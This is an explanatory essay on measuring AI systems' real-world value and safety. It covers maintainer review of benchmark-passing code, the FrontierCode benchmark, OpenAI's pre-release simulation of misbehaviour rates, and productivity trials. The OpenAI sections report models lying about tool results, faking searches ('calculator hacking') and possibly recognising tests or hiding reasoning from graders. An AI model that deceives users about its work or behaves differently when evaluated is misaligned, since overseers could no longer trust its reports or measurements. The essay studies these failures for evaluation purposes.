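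Merge decisions can also depend on whether reviewers think an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on whether they would accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated tests. For routine clean-up, 86.2% were willing if a person had written the change and 73.6% if an AI had. For documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. Reviewers may behave differently in practice, but *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found cases in which maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, rejected contributions because they objected to AI-generated code or because a change looked AI-generated. In most cases, the maintainers gave no reason.

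A forecast of how many AI-written changes a project will merge should account for such rejections, because they reduce the number merged. They do distort a measure of code quality, so reviewers assessing quality should not be told whether AI wrote the code.

### METR's maintainers

METR (March 2026) tested whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can be expected to resolve 60% of real open-source issues. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without being told which solutions came from AI. The solutions covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A maintainer either accepted each solution or requested changes, as in an ordinary review.

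The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the code is bad. On average, they rated the human solutions about 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of their objections must have been minor.

METR used the human solutions to adjust for this strictness:

adjusted rate = share of issues with an accepted solution / 0.68

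In an invented example, a model's solutions pass the tests on 60 of 100 issues, and maintainers accept 24 of those 60. Dividing the overall acceptance rate of 24% by 0.68 gives an adjusted rate of 35%, which is 25 points below the benchmark score of 60%. The unadjusted gap is 36 points.

The actual gap averaged 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), or 34.9 points without the adjustment. It appeared in all three projects but was much larger for pytest (43 points) than for scikit-learn (18 points). METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

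The calculation counts every solution that failed the tests as rejected. This seems reasonable because the maintainers reviewed 31 such solutions to 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one issue, although METR did not choose the 31 at random.

The maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human solutions is less certain because it is based on only 47 solutions, giving a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the invented example, the adjusted rate could be anywhere from 30% to 44%. The acceptance rate would have to be 40%, well below the interval's lower bound of 55%, to close the gap, so this uncertainty affects the gap's size much more than its existence.

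The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as strict with a good AI solution as with a good human one. They may have recognised some of the human solutions, which were already in their projects. If they accepted any for that reason, 68% is too high and the adjusted AI rates are too low. They may also have recognised the style of AI-written code and judged it more harshly.

Some rejected solutions worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the code or did not fix the reported problem.

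### Trends, rankings and what the gap cannot tell us

METR also found that adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the 95% interval includes zero. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the trend went the other way. The study is strong evidence of a gap for these models, but not strong evidence that the gap is growing.

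Some evidence suggests that expert review would also change the ranking. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes based on test results, second only to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50 minutes. It was 2 minutes based on maintainers' reviews, level with the oldest model, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 8 minutes. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. The exact horizons are unreliable because most of the benchmark's tasks take people similar amounts of time and some estimates lie outside that range.

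METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a rejected solution. Better prompts and a round of comments might have fixed many of the faults. The review was also artificial because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. They also agreed to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI solutions.

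Readers cannot calculate a current model's acceptance rate by subtracting 24 points from its score, because the study covered only one benchmark, one harness and models that are now more than a year old. It also used the benchmark's own issues, so it could not show how the models would do on a company's new ones.

### FrontierCode: building the reviewer into the test

One response to METR's finding is to grade code as a maintainer would. In June 2026, the coding company Cognition released a benchmark that does this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task.

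The developers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a maintainer from merging the change, and less serious criteria such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check some criteria. Another check runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Language models judge criteria such as style and design.

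One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines without it. The program's output was the same, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. The tests in SWE-bench Verified would probably not catch a fault like this.

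Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. It also checks for requirements that a careful programmer would infer, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request doesn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one. Among eight models, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

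A wider spread of scores makes models easier to tell apart but doesn't show that the benchmark ranks them as maintainers would. Lu and colleagues say that a maintainer would approve any solution that meets the criteria. They checked the criteria by having each task's author try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, write a valid but unusual one, and produce four solutions of different quality. They report 81% fewer misjudged solutions than on other leading benchmarks, based on their own analysis of AI agents' work.

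These checks are good content evidence, probably better than most coding benchmarks have. They do not include a comparison like METR's, in which maintainers decided whether to accept solutions without knowing their source. Such a comparison would be useful because METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of solutions that their own projects had merged, which suggests that a written list of criteria is unlikely to predict every decision.

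The criteria may also be stricter than real reviewers. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle faults in the merged versions. Grading those merged versions would test this. If many of them failed a blocking criterion, the benchmark would measure a higher standard than mergeability. It could still be useful for comparing models, but a score of 45% would not mean that maintainers would reject the other 55% of solutions.

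Outsiders have little information with which to check the scores because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which covers the previous version, uses results from Cognition's leaderboard and carries the label "Not enough info". It also notes that different models ran in different harnesses.

### Simulating a release before it happens

OpenAI has tested forecasts of misbehaviour, rather than of successful work, against later use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A version of GPT-5 then grades the replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After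 the release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations.

This sample closely matches the target because the users, their requests and much of the context are real. It also reflects how often each kind of request occurs, so researchers don't have to sort tasks into types and reweight them. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results apply only to the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

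For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the results of a tool. They registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced them with final forecasts on 20 April. The two-week measurement period was over by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

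| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates across 60 category-release pairs. Using logarithms keeps the most common kinds of misbehaviour from dominating the result, because a doubling from 2 to 4 counts as much as one from 200 to 400.

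That correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others. A forecaster who only knew which kinds were common would also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, which exist only for disallowed content. Among 13 cases in which the actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

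Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. Neither the old model nor the new one failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change. The results are closer when the comparison includes smaller changes in disallowed content, with the simulation correct on 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts on 16.

The simulation can get the direction of a change right even when its rates are wrong, because the direction depends only on the difference between two simulated rates, and an error common to both cancels out. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 12.2 to 20.2 cases per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the actual rate rose from 11.4 to 38.0.

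The simulation was no better at predicting the rates themselves than assuming no change. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the planned test of whether it was better). As the table shows, it did much better on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

The simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The first result is weak evidence that the simulation is useful when a new model behaves differently, because assuming no change is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed. A developer also can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

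An error in the registered data shows how much the comparison depends on a few categories. The researchers had entered the previous model's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which gave the simulation the better average score. They corrected the error after seeing the results, even though this made their own method look worse.

The largest miss was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation-based forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been closer, though still only about a third of the actual rate.

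### Separating the causes of error

A simulated rate can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's real operating conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations from its own users.

Suppose a behaviour occurs 8 times per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.4 continues its predecessor's conversations in a simulation, 10 times when it continues its own users' conversations in the same simulation, and 40 times in real use. The first two rates differ only in the conversations, so the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 10/8 = 1.25. The last two rates come from the same kind of conversations in different environments, so the environment accounts for a factor of 40/10 = 4. The full error is the product of the two, a factor of 5. If one cause raises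 the rate and the other lowers it, they partly cancel.

In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. The researchers suspect the simulation generated replies with different software than the live product uses, and say they have since fixed this. OpenAI again used production-like conversations to estimate rates before it released GPT-5.5, but the fix needs its own test against later outcomes.

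The split also shows which assumption of the reweighting formula failed. Reweighting can correct for changes in traffic, which alter the mix of tasks, but not for a faulty environment, which changes the rate within each kind of task.

Another experiment used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Public data can therefore give outside researchers some information about how models will behave, though data that more closely match the target deployment produce better forecasts.

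Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had the original session, the matching code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Without these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

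### Does the model notice the simulation?

A forecast could also fail if the model recognised tests (evaluation awareness) and behaved better in them. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional tests, including SWE-bench. It often recognised tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py.

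The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones, as were the rates at which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested or discussed how someone might be checking its work. On all three measures, the simulated and real rates differed by a factor of at most 2.6. This removes one likely reason for a difference in behaviour, but the 21-fold miss shows that a simulation can seem real to a model and still give a bad forecast.

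### The same grader on both sides

OpenAI's comparison uses the same automated grader before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable but hides some of the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model lies about its tools 400 times per 100,000 replies and the grader catches half of the lies. The simulation and the later check would both give a rate of 200 per 100,000, so the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high.

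The problem would be worse if a new model were better at hiding its misbehaviour. For many categories, the grader reads the model's private reasoning, which may show that the model knows a statement is false. If later models' reasoning reveals less, both the forecast and the measured rate could fall while the behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

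*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to correct an automated judge with a smaller set of trusted labels. If experts find misbehaviour in 30% of the replies that the judge scores at 0.8, each reply with that score counts as 0.3 of a case of misbehaviour. This works only if judge scores and expert labels are related in the same way for a new model, so experts would have to label some of that model's replies too.

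This takes a lot of labelling when the behaviour is rare. At 35 cases per 100,000, experts would have to read about 29,000 randomly chosen replies to find ten. They could save work by reading all the replies the grader flags and a random sample of the rest, weighted towards those it scored as borderline. Even a perfect grader can't catch failures that don't appear in the sample, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million.

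### Validating the grader or the forecast

METR had maintainers review the same solutions that the tests had scored, so its study could show that code can pass the tests even when maintainers would reject it. It could not show whether next year's issues will be different. OpenAI applied the same grader to new conversations after a release, so its study could show whether rates measured before the release held afterwards. It could not detect a grader fault that affected both periods equally.

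A company can combine the two designs on a small scale. For example, before March it could record a forecast that reviewers will accept 60% of the model's solutions to the payments team's issues. During the month, experienced staff would review the model's solutions to new issues, mixed with solutions by the company's own programmers and with the names removed. The acceptance rate for the programmers' solutions would show how strict the reviewers are, and the company could compare the model's rate with the forecast. If the new issues are typical of the team's work, about 92 of them are enough to estimate the model's acceptance rate to within ten percentage points.

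## Trials and field studies of people using AI

Finding out whether the payments team gets more done with an AI system requires comparing people who work with and without it. The acceptance rate doesn't show this, even if reviewers accept 60% of the model's solutions to the team's issues, as the company forecast.

### The effect of having the system

The estimand is the average difference between people's results with the system and their results without it:

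effect of access = E[Y(with the system) − Y(without it)]

Y can be hours, errors or any other outcome. As with training runs, nobody can observe both results, with and without the system, for the same person on the same task, so a randomised trial assigns the system to people or tasks at random. This identifies the average effect for the participants, tasks and model version in the trial. The effect may differ for a newer model or a different group of people.

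A model's own accuracy can be a poor guide to this effect, because people may reject good advice and accept bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, for 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Ignoring questions that both got wrong, the gain in accuracy is

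gain = u × a − v × (1 − r)

Here u is the share of questions that only the model gets right, v is the share that only the doctor gets right, a is the rate at which doctors adopt good advice, and r is the rate at which they resist bad advice. If u is 20% and v is 5%, these doctors would gain 11 points.

The doctors trusted the model more when they judged that a citation supported its advice. They then adopted good advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted bad advice 35% of the time instead of 92%. In the example, the gain would be 12.2 points with such citations and 6.4 without. With a weaker model, for which u and v are both 12%, it would be 1.4 points with citations and 3.1 without. Trusting citations would therefore increase the gain with the first model but reduce it with the weaker one. This evidence is limited because some of the overall improvement could have come from the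 doctors looking at the question a second time, and because the citations were not assigned at random.

A trial of one model can show that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a benefit. To find out whether higher scores bring larger benefits, researchers have to test several models and relate each one's effect to its score:

effect of model m = c + b × (score of model m) + remainder

The slope, b, measures how much more users benefit from a model with a better score. Adding participants makes the estimate of each model's effect more precise, but the precision of b also depends on the number of models. By chance alone, the effects will fall in the same order as the scores one time in six with three models and one time in 120 with five.

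Researchers also have to decide when to measure the outcome. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) distinguish how well people do while using AI from what they can do later without it. A student may hand in better homework with a model's help but learn less. To measure lasting change, Mondal and Bhardwaj compare people's ability before and after using AI. This comparison is weak without a control group, because students usually improve over a school year anyway.

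### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

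The estimand was the relative change in time:

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI not allowed] − 1

Using AI increased the time developers took by an estimated 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%), so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Economists had forecast a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

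S measures the effect of permission to use AI, which is what a manager controls. Screen recordings showed that the developers did not use AI in about a sixth of the tasks where they were allowed to. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' own forecasts suggested that the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be somewhat harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Inexperience with the tool seems a less likely cause, since developers did not clearly speed up over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, though they might have later. Dropped tasks don't seem to explain the slowdown either, because developers who had not accidentally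 dropped any slowed down by a similar amount.

Agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects, but they left out tests and documentation. In later work by METR, maintainers rejected many solutions that had passed a benchmark's tests. The trial is good evidence that in early 2025 a strong coding score did not mean a model would save experts time on familiar code. It can't show how the effect changes with a model's score, because nobody assigned the developers to different models.

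### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results from over 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI allowed (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

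Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 20 of 100 hours, or 20%. If the developer leaves three of those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be 5 hours in 70, or 7%. The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the submitted tasks, but those tasks are no longer typical of the developer's work.

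Abandoning tasks after they have been randomly assigned is a more serious problem, because it makes the two groups of tasks different. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks for which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Time has also become harder to measure, since a developer may work on something else while an agent runs.

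Based on interviews, METR thinks AI was likely saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Although the 19% slowdown is a sound result for tools from early 2025, it is therefore a poor estimate for current ones.

### Medical advice for the public

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) compared models working alone with people using the same models. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as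 a search engine.

The models alone, given the full scenarios, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The conversations suggest that people left out symptoms the model needed and often failed to pick the right suggestion out of its answer.

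The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, so a developer who tested only with them would have missed much of the problem. Scores on medical exam questions didn't predict the failures either. The trial included only three models, so it provides little evidence about the slope b, but it refutes the idea that people using a model are as accurate as the model alone.

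Work on customer-service tasks helps explain why tests with simulated users give misleading results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Agents scored lower on hard tasks with simulated users than with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, but higher on moderately hard ones. Because the direction of the error varies with difficulty, a tester can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

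The models in the medical trial are now old, but newer models are not necessarily safer in use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real health conversations in four countries and found that risk did not fall from one model version to the next, even among people who had used consecutive versions. The comparison was not randomised, and people may bring more serious problems to a model they have come to trust. The safety ratings also came from an AI judge.

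### Thirteen models in one experiment

Two experiments by Ali Merali come closer to estimating the slope, because Merali randomly assigned participants to one of 13 models or to none. In the first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. With a model trained on ten times as much computing power, they worked 12.3% faster and their grades were 0.18 standard deviations higher.

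For the second paper, which has the same main title, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report, took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of at least 5 out of 7. Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 and base earnings per minute by 81%.

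Merali also found that each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8% (p ≈ 0.04). This figure may partly reflect the difference between having a model and having none, because Merali assigned the control group a release date of November 2022. If people took 25 minutes without AI and 21 minutes with a model released either 12 or 24 months after that date, a straight line fitted to those three points would fall by 2 minutes a year, even though the newer model was no better than the older one.

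A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6% saving in time, but the p-value of 0.31 implies a confidence interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, though with an interval that wide, compute could account for all of the gain or none. The experiment randomly assigned people to models, so it identifies the difference between two models for these users. Compute was not randomly assigned, however, and larger models also tend to be newer and may differ in other ways.

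The results on quality are more directly relevant to benchmarks. Merali had the models do the analytical and writing tasks alone and graded their answers by the same standard, so the grades are in effect a benchmark of the same tasks that people did with the models' help. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6. People without AI averaged 3.52, while those with AI averaged about 4.3 whether the model was weak or strong (p ≈ 0.85 for any trend).

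Merali concludes that users of the best models made the output worse. They may have edited good drafts badly, or their instructions may have produced worse drafts than the model writes when working alone. Either way, a model's score on a task did not predict the quality of people's work with it on the same task. This is not a general rule, since quality did improve with compute in the translation experiment. Participants in the second experiment had only a chat window, so the results may not apply to agents that do whole tasks.

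### A company that doubled its output

Two recent field studies followed programmers who chose when to use AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered that merged pull requests per engineer double within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

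That ratio also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To account for this, He et al. used difference-in-differences, comparing these employees with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use, assuming both groups' output would otherwise have changed equally.

Most of this gain comes from a term for accumulated use. Developers who write more code also accumulate more use, so their higher output may partly explain their use. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size.

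The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much after adoption, while the lightest users gained nothing. Learning over time is one explanation for this difference, but the average gain levelled off after the first month, so time alone did not make people more productive.

The company's data also cover the releases of three new models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which did much better than earlier models on coding benchmarks. AI users did not clearly gain more than non-users after any of these releases. So few developers still worked without AI (36 after the last release) that the study could have missed a substantial benefit, and it could not detect one that reached all developers at once.

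Counting pull requests leaves out work that moved elsewhere, such as to reviewers. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure might miss slower damage to the code.

### From code to released software

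In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% when developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% when they added autonomous agents. The number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

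The contrast between 180% and 30% is somewhat unfair. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't release software directly. The 30% therefore covers only the first two kinds of tool, for which the rise in commits is 140%, still much larger than the rise in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more human work. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (a simplification), output is

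Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code, with no change in the human effort of testing, reviewing and releasing it, raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. A coding benchmark mostly tests a model's contribution to the code.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had grown but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. AI's effect on programming therefore appears very large, moderate or absent, depending on the outcome measured. The number of commits is a poor guide for an employer who pays for finished products.

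Nobody assigned the tools at random, so developers may have adopted them just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that activity diverged before adoption, and ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check. They also compared their results for code completion with *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which combines three field experiments in which companies gave the tool to a random subset of 4,867 developers. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Demirer and colleagues found a 36% rise in commits for code completion alone, which is consistent with that estimate. No such experiment supports their much larger figures for agents.

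### Do better scores get more work done?

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examines what happened to developers' merged pull requests when they had models with higher benchmark scores, a question the other coding studies leave open. It concludes that the higher scores did not really translate into more finished work. The paper explains that any study of this kind faces two difficulties: the first people to use a new model may be more experienced, and the same person may give a better model different tasks.

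The finding is evidence against using coding scores to forecast a team's output. The better models may still have been useful, because merged pull requests vary in size and developers may have saved time without submitting more. The benchmarks may also be flawed. The paper mentions gains on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

### Faster trials

The AI models used in a trial may be out of date by the time it ends. David Rein of METR described measures of real-world impact as often lagging and hard to interpret at a Stanford conference in April 2026, according to *From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact* by Guo, Murthy and colleagues.

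A cheaper substitute for a trial is to estimate the time saved from records of people's work with AI. In a February 2026 analysis, METR used a language model to estimate from transcripts how long the work in 5,305 sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The resulting time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Epoch AI points out that such comparisons overstate productivity gains. If a programmer spends an hour with AI on a chart that would take 13 hours by hand, the calculation counts 12 hours saved, but without AI the programmer might never have made the chart.

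Trials can also be faster if researchers reuse their tasks. METR is considering experiments in which everybody gets the same fixed tasks, with or without AI. Researchers could then test each new model on new participants and compare them with earlier groups. They would still need a small new group without AI each time, to check that the pool of participants and their skills had not changed. Fixed tasks also prevent people from holding back tasks they would rather do with AI, though they are less realistic than the developers' own tasks.

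Another option is to randomly assign people to an old or new model. Nobody would then have to work without AI, which was the main reason METR's developers gave for not taking part. The trial would measure the effect of an upgrade, and with several pairs of models, researchers could see whether larger gains in benchmark score bring larger gains for users.

The differences between successive models may be small, so these trials need many tasks. If an upgrade saves 8% of people's time and the logarithm of completion time has a standard deviation of 0.7, a trial would need about 1,100 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving. If adjusting for how long each task usually took in earlier trials cuts the standard deviation to 0.4, about 360 tasks per model are enough.
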